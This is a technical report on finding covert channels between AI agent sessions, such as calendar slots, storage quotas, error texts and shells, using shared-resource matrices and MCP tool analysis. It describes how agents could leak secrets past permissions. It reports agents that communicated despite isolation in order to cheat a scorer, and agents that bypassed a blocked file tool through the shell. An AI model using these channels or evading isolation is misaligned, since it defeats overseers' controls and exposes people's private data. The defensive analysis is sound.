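# Detecting covert information channels among an AI agent's tools and permissions

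## What a covert channel is, and why an agent's permissions do not rule it out

A covert channel lets parties communicate when a security policy forbids it, through something that was not designed to carry data. The idea comes from operating-system security of the 1970s, where the parties were programs on a shared computer. For example, one program could signal another by filling the disk, which the other program could detect. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which also run side by side on shared systems, under permissions that should prevent some of them from communicating.

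An agent is a language model that can act. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes it as a model plus a harness. The model generates text specifying what to do next. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns this text into file reads, commands and network requests, and it contains the rules about which of them to allow. Each operation the model can request is a tool, which has a name, takes arguments, returns a result and may have side effects, such as booking a room. The result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next call. The model's context is everything available to it at that moment: its instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier calls. A session is one running instance of an agent, with its own context and permissions. A permission is a rule that lets a session use a given tool on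 a given object.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how a developer puts data behind an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as a client. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives examples such as an assistant with access to its user's calendar and notes, or a company chatbot that queries several databases. With the release of 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. That release also removed the protocol's own notion of a session, so "session" here is not an MCP term. Servers can still keep state between calls. For example, a server that keeps a shopping basket now returns an identifier, which the model passes back with each call.

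The example throughout is a small office where two sessions, Personnel and Support, work for the same company. Personnel handles staff records, including who is about to lose their job, and Support answers customers. Both book rooms in the same calendar and save files under the same storage quota. Information must not pass from Personnel to Support.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a service program written by someone else. The customer wants the service's answer but does not want the service to pass the data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot do this. Lampson pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than bad work, because the customer receives the wrong answer when the service computes badly but generally sees no sign of a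 leak.

Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with the service writing to a file in its owner's directory or sending the owner a message. The rest are less obvious. The service can create a temporary file, as any program may need to, and the owner can check at intervals whether the file exists. It can encode a few bits in the bill. If the operating system stops programs from reading and writing a file at the same time, the service can open a file or leave it closed, and a second program can tell which by trying to open the file itself. Lampson showed that three such files, one for the data and two to keep the programs in step, are enough to send a steady stream of bits. Finally, the service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can measure the slowdown. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code can get the message through as long as the service has some effect on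 the machine's speed.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would certainly stop all these leaks. Lampson called this rule quite impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. An agent under the same rule would have no tools. The remaining option was to list every channel and block each one, but Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

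### Storage channels, timing channels and implicit flows

Lampson distinguished leaks through storage, leaks through legitimate outputs such as the bill, and "covert" leaks through things not intended to transfer information at all, such as the load on the machine. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer defined the term more broadly. Overt channels use data objects, which are things people normally regard as containers for data, such as files, buffers, and input and output devices. Covert channels use anything else that can hold a signal, such as file locks, flags that mark a device as busy, and the passing of time. Lampson's trick with the open file, which he classed as a storage channel, is therefore covert under Kemmerer's definition, a difference Kemmerer noted in a footnote. Later usage followed Kemmerer, as does the rest of this report.

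In a storage channel, the sender changes a value and the receiver detects the change. Kemmerer gave four minimum conditions: both sides have access to the same attribute (one observable property of a shared object), the sender can change it, the receiver can detect the change, and the two have some way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order. The office calendar meets the first three. Suppose Personnel books the small meeting room for Friday at three whenever a dismissal is coming, and otherwise leaves it free. Support can then learn of a dismissal by asking which rooms are free, even if the calendar hides the meeting's title and organiser. Ten such slots carry ten bits, enough to single out one employee among 1,024.

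In a timing channel, the sender changes how long the receiver's task takes, and the receiver needs a clock to detect the change. Suppose the Personnel and Support sessions share a document-search tool that handles one request at a time. When Personnel runs a long search, Support's short search takes eight seconds instead of one. A language model has no built-in clock, but it can measure the delay from time stamps in tool results.

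Some covert channels do not fit clearly into either the storage or the timing class, as Wray (1992) discussed. A shared cache, for example, holds stored data, but a user detects that data because a repeated request comes back faster. An analyst who looks for both kinds of channel does not need to decide which kind a cache is.

An implicit flow reveals information through someone's choice of action, or through their inaction, without any data being copied. The textbook example is a program that sets a public variable to 1 if a secret is true and to 0 if it is false. No instruction copies the secret, but anyone who reads the public variable learns it. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning devised a check that can prove that a program's supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input. The check is simple enough to build into a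 compiler, and they named the confinement problem as an important application.

Suppose an agent called Personnel reads a note about an employee's knee operation and then books a room on the ground floor instead of the usual one upstairs. The booking request contains none of the note's text, but a colleague who looks at the calendar may still guess the reason for the change. This is an implicit flow because the secret influenced which room the agent chose, and it is also a storage channel because the calendar made that choice visible to somebody else.

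### Why access control misses these channels

Access control checks whether a session may perform a given operation on a given object. Suppose the shared quota stands at 99 of 100 gigabytes. Personnel saves a one-gigabyte file in its own folder. Support then tries to save a short note in its own folder, and the save fails because no space is left. Both calls correctly passed the permission check, since each session may write to its own folder, and neither session opened the other's files. Yet Support's save failed because of what Personnel had just done. If Personnel saves or does not save according to some secret, Support can learn one bit of that secret from whether its own save fails.

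This example is about as old as the subject. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting at MITRE, an American research organisation, with the team building a security kernel (the core of an operating system that enforces its access rules) for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. Millen had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model. Roughly, that model lets a process read only data at or below its own level of secrecy and write only data at or above it, so that secrets don't pass to a lower level. Millen found it "profoundly disturbing" when the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota.

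The proof was correct, but it covered only reads and writes of the objects in the model, and a process that runs into a full quota is not reading anybody's file. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, from the documentation of an early time-sharing system, explains that a covert channel needs some piece of information that processes can both write and read and that has no access label. Its classic example is filling a system-wide resource. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. A quota, for example, has to refuse some requests to do its job. Later theory therefore focused on effects instead of permissions. The best known of the newer properties, noninterference, requires that one party's actions make no difference to what another can observe.

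Refusals deserve particular suspicion in agent systems because designers deliberately make them informative. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, client software should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its call and try again. But if Support gets "access denied" when it asks for a file called "redundancies-march", and "no such file" when it asks for a made-up name, it can tell that the first file exists even though it can't read it. The list of tools can also leak information, because a server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. A change in those permissions can then become visible before anyone has called a tool.

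### What is new with agents

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three ways in which agents differ from chatbots. Agents hold delegated authority, keep state between steps, and interact with untrusted environments. Programs in the older literature could do all of that too. The harder difference to analyze is how an agent chooses its next action. An analyst can read an ordinary program and work out which variables influence a given write, but a language model chooses each call from its whole context, which can include the user's request, a salary table and a stranger's email. Once Personnel has read one confidential record, any later room, file name, search term or order of calls may depend on it, and no line of code would show whether it does.

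In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested what a website could infer about an agent's private context from the pages the agent chose to request, when no request contained anything sensitive. Across four agents and three underlying models, they recovered the concepts in users' queries with an average F1 score of 0.89. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true items recovered with the share of guesses that were correct.) For user profiles built up over several exchanges, the score was 0.80. Four existing defences, including one that tracks sensitive data as it moves through the agent, changed the recovery by less than 0.03. The site was designed to probe its visitors, so a passive observer would presumably learn less. Still, when the researchers made the agent fetch pages in a way that did not depend on the private context, the score for queries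 fell to 0.39, which is good evidence that the agent's choice of pages carried the information.

The sender has changed as well. In the operating-system literature it was usually a planted Trojan horse, and Kemmerer assumed that a covert channel needs collusion between the sender and the receiver. An agent can become a sender without anyone replacing its software, because planted text may be enough. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote in March that language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. In the office, a job application with a few sentences addressed to the agent could turn Personnel into a colluding sender. The maintainers added that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. A case from July 2026, in which two individually acceptable decisions together leaked secrets, supports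 their point. Help Net Security reported that the security researcher Elad Meged had recovered the secrets from an agent pipeline in which one step approved a command that looked safe and another published the output by default.

An agent may also send information because doing so helps it pursue a goal its operators never gave it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluations found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many of them were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer.

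An agent may also leak information with no aim beyond its task. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes, which they presented to each agent as its own. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation. No prompt mentioned other agents. When the store was in fact shared, both of these agents submitted the right joint answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version of the experiment. When the stores were private but had the same interface, this happened in no runs. For one model, the effect depended on one ordinary sentence in the prompt, which asked the agent to check its workspace again before submitting. Without that sentence, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

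A store for notes is a data container, so in Kemmerer's terms this path was overt, and only the sharing was hidden. Abrahamsson and colleagues also note that reading another agent's entry does not show an intention to communicate. Intention hardly matters for a security policy, because an agent that saves its working where another will look has passed the information on. A search for channels therefore has to cover every way information could flow, whether or not the sender meant to share it.

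### Channels through tools, and hidden meanings in text

Agents that may communicate only about certain subjects can hide forbidden content inside permitted messages, for instance in the choice of words in a harmless summary. Millen calls this information hiding and distinguishes it from covert channels. To find the hidden content, a defender has to study the messages. Personnel and Support exchange no messages, so a defender has to study the calendar, the quota and anything else both sessions can touch.

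## Deciding which flows are forbidden and listing what is shared

The room calendar can carry information from Personnel to Support, but it is a covert channel only because the company's policy forbids this flow. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1993), written by a US government body for vendors and evaluators of secure computer systems, stresses this dependence on policy. An analyst therefore has to settle the policy before looking for channels, because without one there is no way to tell a leak from colleagues using a shared calendar as intended.

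### Domains, observers and directions

The analyst starts by listing every session that could send or receive information, and every observer outside the system. These outside observers are easy to overlook because they need no permissions. A customer sees Support's emails, a website's operator can see which pages an agent requests, and the company that runs a tool server may log every call.

Next, the analyst groups sessions, data and observers into domains within which information may move freely. Two Support sessions that answer different customers can share a domain if the company accepts that one customer's details might reach the other. Otherwise each session needs its own domain.

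The analyst then decides which directions of flow to forbid between each pair of domains. The office has three domains (Personnel, Support and the outside world) and therefore six directions. The policy forbids two, from Personnel to Support and from Personnel to the outside. It allows the other four because customers and job applicants write in, Support has to write to customers, and nobody objects to Personnel learning how busy Support is.

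The National Computer Security Center contrasted a one-way policy like this with a stricter one that keeps two parties apart in both directions. Under the stricter policy, the storage quota would be a channel both ways, because Personnel also notices when Support fills it. The office policy permits that flow from Support to Personnel, but it can still help someone leak information in the other direction. According to the Center's guide, the receiver can use a permitted path back to the sender to keep the two synchronized.

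Some policies guard against bad input instead of leaks. In the guide's example, an accounts program that prints cheques contains a Trojan horse, and a user with no authority over payments can tell it what to print through a covert channel. With agents, a stranger's text could similarly steer Personnel, and a company worried about this would also restrict the flow from the outside to Personnel. The office example deals only with secrecy, so it allows that flow.

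Searching for covert channels makes little sense while an open route exists. If Personnel may email Support whenever it judges a message harmless, planted instructions can make it email the secret. For this reason, the guide excluded policies that leave sharing to each user's discretion.

Kemmerer ruled out two more cases. If two parties in the same domain are already allowed to communicate, a hidden path between them breaks no rule. A party that can detect only its own changes also gains no new information. In Kemmerer's sample system, for example, a program that tries to write to a file can find out whether it holds the lock on that file, but only that program could have taken the lock in its own name.

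With agents, this second exception depends on where one session ends and the next begins. Suppose Personnel saves a note today and reads it tomorrow. If tomorrow's session is for a manager who isn't allowed to see today's records, the two sessions belong to different domains and the note carries information between them, even though Personnel appears to be sensing its own change. The analyst should therefore assign domains to sessions rather than to named agents.

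### When one session holds both the secret and the outgoing tool

A single session can often both read private data and send messages. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has one tool to list events, one to change an event and one to send email. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues and mentions details of the appointment, even though no attacker is involved.

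An analyst who looked only for flows between sessions would miss this leak, because there is just one session. The analyst can find it by counting Bob as an observer and treating the session's context as a place that holds information. Once the context contains the appointment, it belongs to the user's private domain, and the email tool can send information from there directly to Bob's domain without using a quota or lock.

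Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious policy could forbid the agent from sending email after it has listed events. But the agent has to list events to find the clash, so this policy would stop it from telling anyone about the change. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the context before the agent writes the email, which would keep the name of the appointment out of the text. Bob would still learn that something more important had come up at noon, because the private appointment determined the new time. If even that disclosure is unacceptable, the user has to approve the message or the agent should not do this job.

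### Deriving forbidden flows from possible harms

So far, the policy has come from common sense. Doshi and colleagues propose to derive it from a hazard analysis, using a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) that engineers apply to aircraft and self-driving cars. They adapt it to agents in five steps:

1. List the people the agent affects, including those who never use it.
2. Write down what each of them values.
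3. Turn each value around to get a possible loss.
4. Work out which behaviour of the system could cause that loss.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.

The calendar agent's user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information, and the behaviour that causes it is an email containing that information. The other attendees value prompt news, so their loss is late notice. In the office, an employee would want to hear about a dismissal from their manager first. The loss is that a colleague finds out earlier, and Personnel could cause it by booking a room in a pattern that reveals the dismissal. The requirement should then be that nothing in a personnel file may affect what Support can observe, because only keeping names out of messages would not prevent this.

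Doshi and colleagues turned their requirements into two rules precise enough for software to check. Under the privacy rule, event details and anything derived from them are hidden from people not attending, and emails may not contain private data that the recipient isn't allowed to see. The notification rule requires an email to every attendee immediately after each change. Read strictly, the rules conflict, because the meeting's new time derives from the private appointment, and the privacy rule therefore forbids the email to Bob that the notification rule requires. The user can resolve this by confirming that the time may be shared, but someone must first notice that the time can reveal information about the private appointment.

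To enforce such rules, a program outside the agent would check each call. It would block some flows, require others, let safe ones through and ask the user about the rest. The program would need labels that show what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. Doshi and colleagues want MCP servers to supply these labels. But people don't normally think of a storage quota as data, so it is unlikely to get a confidentiality label.

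The evidence for the proposal is still limited. Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every run of a model up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found private data reaching an outside email. With them, it found no violation, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants. This supports the logic of the rules for the tools as modelled. The researchers had yet to build the checking program or try the process on real tools.

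The adapted method is also shorter than the usual one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes standard STPA as modelling a system as a hierarchy of controllers, with actions passing down and feedback passing up, then listing unsafe actions and tracing how each could happen. A diagram of the feedback would at least include the message "storage full", but nothing in the five steps leads an analyst to the quota. A hazard analysis can therefore identify the forbidden directions of flow but not list the ways around them.

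Few companies will find a ready-made policy to copy. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. They found that 61% gave no requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals that no one could verify, such as refusing "unsafe" requests. The remaining 15% had verifiable rules, and all concerned agents built for a fixed range of tasks. On three of these benchmarks, software could enforce 74% of the requirements, mostly by simple checks on individual calls. Such checks can enforce a rule against cancelling a flight the passenger has already taken, but they don't work for the office, where each call may be valid by itself.

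### Listing shared objects and splitting them into attributes

Once the policy is settled, the analyst lists every resource that sessions in different domains can both reach. The list includes obvious entries such as files, calendars, tickets and inboxes, along with the things they depend on, such as disks, user accounts, access keys and servers. A recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics time-sharing system, includes the broad rule that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". Its examples include demand for the processor and the loading of a disk cache. Similarly, two agents that use the same access key share its rate limit, even if they never read or write the same data.

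Each object then has to be split into attributes, because two sessions may see different properties of it. Kemmerer noted that one program may be able to tell only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, splits a file into existence, size and secrecy level. The split matters because writing to the file changes only its size, while creating or destroying it changes all three. According to the National Computer Security Center's guide, two variables can stay together as one if nobody can view or change them separately.

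The following checklist covers attributes that agent tools commonly expose.

| Attribute | How one session can change it | How another can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Creates or deletes a file or event | Lists a folder, or tries to reuse the name |
| Size or count | Adds text or records | Reads a length, a total or the next number in a series |
| Timestamp | Edits an object | Sorts objects by date of last change |
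| Lock | Opens a document for editing | Finds that it cannot edit the document |
| Unread flag | Opens a message in a shared inbox | Sees that the message no longer counts as new |
| Quota | Saves or deletes files | Tries to save a file and fails |
| Rate limit | Sends many requests with a shared key | Gets a reply telling it to wait |
| Cache | Looks up an item | Gets the same item faster than usual |
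| Error text | Puts an object in a state that blocks an operation | Reads why the operation failed |
| Agent memory | Writes a note | Finds the note in its context later |
| Log | Makes a call that the server records | Reads the log or a usage total |

Error texts are worth checking one by one, because a sensible convention can create a channel. The guide describes a Unix system in which a low-secrecy user can try to remove a directory that holds high-secrecy files. Unix removes a directory only if it is empty, so a high-secrecy program can send one bit by leaving a file in the directory or taking it out. Multics allowed users to remove non-empty directories, so it didn't have this channel. Changing the Unix rule would have closed the channel, but existing programs might have relied on the rule.

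Counts can be just as revealing. The guide's examples from Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, include the number of free disk blocks and the identifiers assigned to new processes. If a ticket system numbers its tickets in order, someone who opens two tickets an hour apart can work out how many tickets other people opened in between.

A first list will be incomplete. Kemmerer's formal description of the sample system included an attribute that the English description lacked, the stored result of asking whether a file was locked or open. Kemmerer also warned that the finished program might add channels, because real tables have a limited size and can overflow. Code for auditing, debugging and measuring performance is worth checking separately. According to the guide, much of this code in one carefully checked system was not in the formal specification, yet it could still contain variables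 that made channels possible.

The analyst can cross off the list anything that never changes and anything that only one domain can affect and observe. For example, a fixed set of permissions can come off the list, but one that can grow during a run has to stay on it.

### Why a shell defeats a list made tool by tool

This procedure works best when each tool does one narrow thing. A shell can run any command the agent types, and a code-execution tool is similarly broad. A session with a shell may be able to list folders, check free disk space, read timestamps and see which programs are running. Describing the shell only as a tool that "runs commands" would miss most of the table above.

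Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents for this problem: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, the file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but a shell command could write there. Shell commands could do the same in the other two agents' most permissive modes. When a real model ran Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The default modes had stronger protection. Codex CLI used the operating system to confine the process, and Claude Code asked for approval.

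Network checks had the same weakness. The dedicated web tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination host, but the shell reached an internal host in all three products.

Li and colleagues also found shared state that a list of tool names would not reveal. Notes saved at user level appeared in later sessions on every project, and deleting the note file left a copy in the transcript. One process could read another's environment variables, which may hold access keys, if both ran under the same user account. The agents set no limits on files, memory or tokens, but storage still belongs on the list of shared resources because sessions without separate allowances share the disk.

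A program can permit actions that a model usually doesn't take. In scripted tests, a shell write by any of the three agents overwrote a change someone else had just made to the same file. When a real model chose the actions, the other person's change survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model either reread the file or added to the end. The file's contents still belong on the list, since nothing in the software would stop a model with other instructions from overwriting the change.

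These tests covered specific versions of three products, used one model, and ran without a human present. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. But a single success shows that the path exists, which is enough for listing what is shared. Li and colleagues tested whether boundaries held but did not test whether anyone could signal through them, so each shared item still needs to be checked for actual channels.

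When a session has a shell, the analyst should therefore start from everything its user account can reach. Controls can also work at that level. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that monitors an agent's actions at the operating system, whichever tool caused them. Of 106 tasks on which an unprotected agent did something unsafe, the system stopped the action in time in 78. In the other 28, the agent finished without triggering a rule, in some cases because the harm lay in the wording of a message, which could not be checked at the operating system. A calendar on a remote server would be similarly hard to monitor, since the operating system may detect only a network connection. Doshi and colleagues conclude, more restrictively, that companies should prefer agents with a narrow task, because nobody can state precise requirements for an agent that may do anything.

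### The office example

The office agents have narrow tasks and no shell. Their list comes down to six attributes, each with a letter:

| Letter | Attribute | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| P | Contents of the personnel file | Personnel |
| H | Personnel's context | Personnel |
| S | Status of one room slot, free or taken | Shared |
| Q | Amount of storage used | Shared |
| C | Support's context | Support |
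| X | Contents of an outside mailbox | Outside |

Each session has three tools:

| Session | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | `read_personnel` | Look up an employee's record |
| Personnel | `book_room` | Book the room slot |
| Personnel | `save_note` | Save a note in Personnel's folder |
| Support | `check_room` | Find out whether the slot is free |
| Support | `upload_attachment` | Save a customer's attachment in Support's folder |
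| Support | `send_email` | Write to the outside mailbox |

The policy forbids any flow from P or H to C or X. No permission directly violates it, since Support has no tool that opens the personnel file and Personnel has none that sends email. The two sessions share only S and Q, so any forbidden flow has to pass through one of them. The one-line purposes are too brief to show whether it can. For instance, they don't specify whether `upload_attachment` reports a full disk, which determines whether Support can reference Q at all.

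## Establishing what each tool reads and changes

The one-line purpose of `upload_attachment` does not show whether Support can use it to detect a full disk. To settle such questions, the analyst makes a table with attributes as rows and tools as columns. An R (reference) in a cell means the tool depends on the attribute, and an M (modification) means the tool can change it. A tool's entries and the evidence for each make up its specification.

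The analyst usually has to build this specification from scattered evidence. An MCP tool typically comes with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025, *Parasites in the Toolchain*). The developer may add a few standard annotations. For anything else, the analyst has to read the source code or run the tool.

### The rule for R and M

A tool gets an M for an attribute if at least one possible call would leave the attribute with a different value, even if that change isn't the purpose of the call. For example, opening a message in a shared inbox clears its unread flag, so a tool for reading messages gets an M for that flag.

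A tool gets an R for an attribute if the caller learns something about that attribute from the operation. Bill Young's lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin illustrate a common mistake with an operation called CREATE, which makes a file with a given name if no file of that name exists anywhere on the system and otherwise does nothing. Young gives CREATE no R for existence because the file exists after the call in either case and CREATE returns no message, so the caller can't tell whether somebody else had already made the file. The mistake is to mark an R because the caller knows afterwards that the file exists. If CREATE returned "name already in use", it would need an R.

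To apply the rule, the analyst can imagine two copies of the system that differ only in the attribute and ask whether the caller would get a different answer.

Kemmerer used a broader rule, which also counts attributes that affect what an operation does but not what it returns. In his sample system, Lock_File locks a file for writing only if nobody has it open for reading, and it doesn't report whether it succeeded. Kemmerer still marked R for the set of current readers, because the caller can use another operation, File_Locked, to find out whether the lock took effect.

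Kemmerer's rule would also give CREATE an R, with good reason. A new file gets the caller's secrecy level, but an existing file keeps its level, so a caller who later learns the file's level may be able to tell whether the file existed before the call. The broader rule is safer for agents because an unnecessary R only takes the analyst some time, while a missing one can cause the analyst to overlook a flow. The office example therefore marks R whenever an attribute can affect either a tool's result or what the tool changes.

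This rule also covers the language model's context. The model generates a tool's arguments from everything in its context, so every tool gets an R for the context of the session that calls it. If the tool returns anything informative, the result enters the context, so the tool also gets an M for it. Kemmerer treated a process's buffer, the memory it copies data to and from, in the same way. Writing a file references the buffer, and reading a file modifies it.

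### Reading the description

Kemmerer suggested looking for keywords in English descriptions. "If", "checks", "reads" and "copy from" usually point to a reference, and "change", "set", "replace" and "copy to" point to a modification. His example is Write_File, which replaces a file's contents with the contents of the current process's buffer if the file is locked and the current process locked it. The "if" condition contains three references: whether the file is locked, who locked it and which process is running. The new contents come from the buffer, which is a fourth reference. The only modification is to the file's contents.

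The method reveals much less about `upload_attachment`, whose description is "Save a customer's attachment in Support's folder". "Save" clearly means a change to the folder, but the folder isn't on the office's list of shared attributes because only Support can reach it. The description doesn't contain "if" or "checks", and it doesn't mention the quota. We should expect such omissions, because developers write descriptions mainly to help a model choose the right tool, and that choice rarely depends on how the storage works.

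Kemmerer advised marking R in every row when a formal specification leaves an outcome open, because an undefined result could be anything, including a value computed from a secret variable. In his sample system, for example, the answer from File_Locked is undefined if the caller has no write access to the file. The description of `upload_attachment` doesn't cover failures, so this rule would add an R for the storage quota and another for the room calendar, which the tool almost certainly doesn't consult. With hundreds of tools, the table would fill with doubtful entries, so it is worth looking for evidence to narrow them down.

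Zhao and colleagues tested how far descriptions can go on a large scale. Their system, MCP-SEC, looks for tools that an attacker could combine to steal private data. It collected 1,360 servers from three public listings, connected to each one and stored the details of 12,230 tools. A language model then read all the tools of a server together and looked for three capabilities:

| Capability | What it means for the table |
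|---|---|
| Fetching text from outside | R for the outside source, M for the context |
| Reading private data | R for the private data, M for the context |
| Sending data out | R for the context, M for the outside destination |

Three people checked the model's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that appeared to have at least one of the capabilities.

MCP-SEC then tried to run these tools. For each suspected capability, it generated a request that named the tool. A program simulating a keyboard and mouse typed the request into an AI application such as the code editor Cursor. Where possible, MCP-SEC also planted recognisable data to see whether the tool picked it up or sent it out. A language model judged the logs, and three people again checked its judgments. They confirmed suspected capabilities in 1,062 tools on 370 servers, or 19% of the tools flagged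 from descriptions and 8.7% of all tools.

The descriptions of the other 81% of flagged tools may still be accurate. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers could not easily get, for example because registration required a credit card. Others depended on databases or desktop programs, and several did not run reliably even when set up correctly. An analyst should therefore keep an entry that comes from a description even if a test fails to confirm it.

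The language model was fairly accurate at reading descriptions. It found 98.0% of the capabilities in the human labels, and 85.5% of the capabilities it reported were correct. But the human reviewers worked from the model's summaries and reasoning, with the original descriptions for reference, so their labels were not independent of the model. The figures also don't measure what the descriptions left out, since the reviewers at this stage had no other evidence about what the tools did. MCP-SEC would have missed the quota anyway, because noticing a full disk is not one of its three capabilities.

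Still, this method produced a first draft of the table with little human effort. The human check of the descriptions took 71 hours in total, or about 21 seconds per tool.

### What annotations add

Annotations are short statements about a tool that its developer can attach in a standard form. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification has included them since its version of 26 March 2025. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, list the four properties they cover:

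- whether the tool is read-only;
- whether it is destructive;
- whether it is idempotent, meaning that repeating the same call has no further effect;
- whether it reaches outside its local environment.

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations may change or destroy things and contact outside services.

These properties help with M but hardly with R. If a tool is truly read-only, the analyst can leave out every M except the one for the caller's context. But a read-only tool could reference any attribute in the table, and the annotation doesn't show which ones. An annotation that the tool contacts outside services at least suggests an entry for some outside attribute.

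Developers may also disagree about what counts as a change. A search tool seems read-only, but each search uses part of a shared rate limit and may leave an item in a cache. An honest developer would mark `upload_attachment` as neither read-only nor destructive. Those annotations allow for the tool using storage, but they don't identify the quota, and no annotation exists to show that an upload can fail when the quota is full.

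A dishonest developer can attach false annotations. Under the November specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), clients should consider annotations untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the draft for July 2026 kept this wording. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol also has no mechanism to ensure that a tool's code matches its advertised behaviour. Accepting annotations only from trusted servers reduces the risk of deliberate lies, but a trusted developer can still forget about the quota.

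The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that a client might automatically approve read-only tools from a trusted server and ask the user to confirm destructive ones. This makes sense for preventing damage, but read-only tools deserve just as much attention in a search for covert channels. In the office, Support would use the read-only tool `check_room` to receive a signal through the calendar.

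By March 2026 there were five proposals for new annotations. The maintainers cite a suggestion to mark tools that read private data, receive untrusted content or can send data out. It would also prevent any session exposed to untrusted content from combining all three. These marks would help with the calendar agent that emailed a colleague about a medical appointment, because one of its tools reads private data and another sends email. But the quota would probably go unmarked, as it would with confidentiality labels.

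### Tracing the code

Source code is often the best evidence because it can show conditions and side effects that the developer left out of the description. According to Kemmerer, the analyst should mark M for every variable on the left-hand side of an assignment, since the assignment gives it a new value. Variables on the right-hand side get an R, as do variables in a condition that decides which part of the program runs.

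The core of `upload_attachment` might look like this:

```
if used + size > limit:
    return "storage full"
write(file)
used = used + size
return "saved"
```

The variable `used` holds the amount of storage in use, which is attribute Q. The tool gets an R for Q because `used` appears in the condition, and an M because `used` also appears on the left of an assignment. The description gave neither entry.

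Many servers would not contain this code. They would call the operating system or a storage service to write the file and pass on any error, so the analyst could read every line of the server without finding a variable for the quota. Kemmerer also warned about such side effects. In his example, an ordinary instruction needs memory that is currently on disk, and the operating system updates its own tables to bring it in. The analyst therefore has to follow calls into other software, or mark the entries that this software could plausibly cause.

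*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a system that traces data through the code of MCP servers without running it. The system first has to find the function that handles each tool. This is hard because a server may pass all calls through one general function that chooses the handler by name. The researchers inspected 200 projects and found several ways of connecting tools to their code.

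MCP-BiFlow then traces a call's arguments forward to sensitive operations such as shell commands, file access and network requests. It also traces the tool's output backward to find out whether it contains data from a file, website or other source. Suppose a tool fetches a web page. The forward trace leads from the web address in the arguments to the network request, and the backward trace leads from the returned text to the website's response. In the table, the caller's context gets an R because it supplied the address and an M because the returned text ends up there. The website gets an R because its text appears in the result. The request may also change something, such as the website's log.

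In a test on 32 known vulnerabilities, MCP-BiFlow found 30. It missed the other two because it didn't handle some ways of passing values between functions. The best of four other code-analysis programs found 11. All 32 cases were vulnerable, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

MCP-BiFlow also scanned 15,452 repositories and reported 549 groups of suspicious paths. The researchers manually reviewed these and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. They used strict criteria because they planned to report the problems to developers, so the rejected cases were not all mistakes. But in many of them, the caller's input could not control the target of the operation. Code analysis tends to report paths that look possible but don't work in practice, which is acceptable for a first table as long as someone checks the entries later.

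One confirmed case shows how far a tool's description can differ from its code. A text-editing server offered a tool for viewing files. If the caller gave it a folder instead, the tool inserted the folder's path into a shell command that listed the contents. It checked only that the path was absolute (started from the top of the file system), so the path could also contain further commands. An analyst who relied on the description would mark R for the contents of files but miss the R and M that the code requires for everything a shell on that server can reach.

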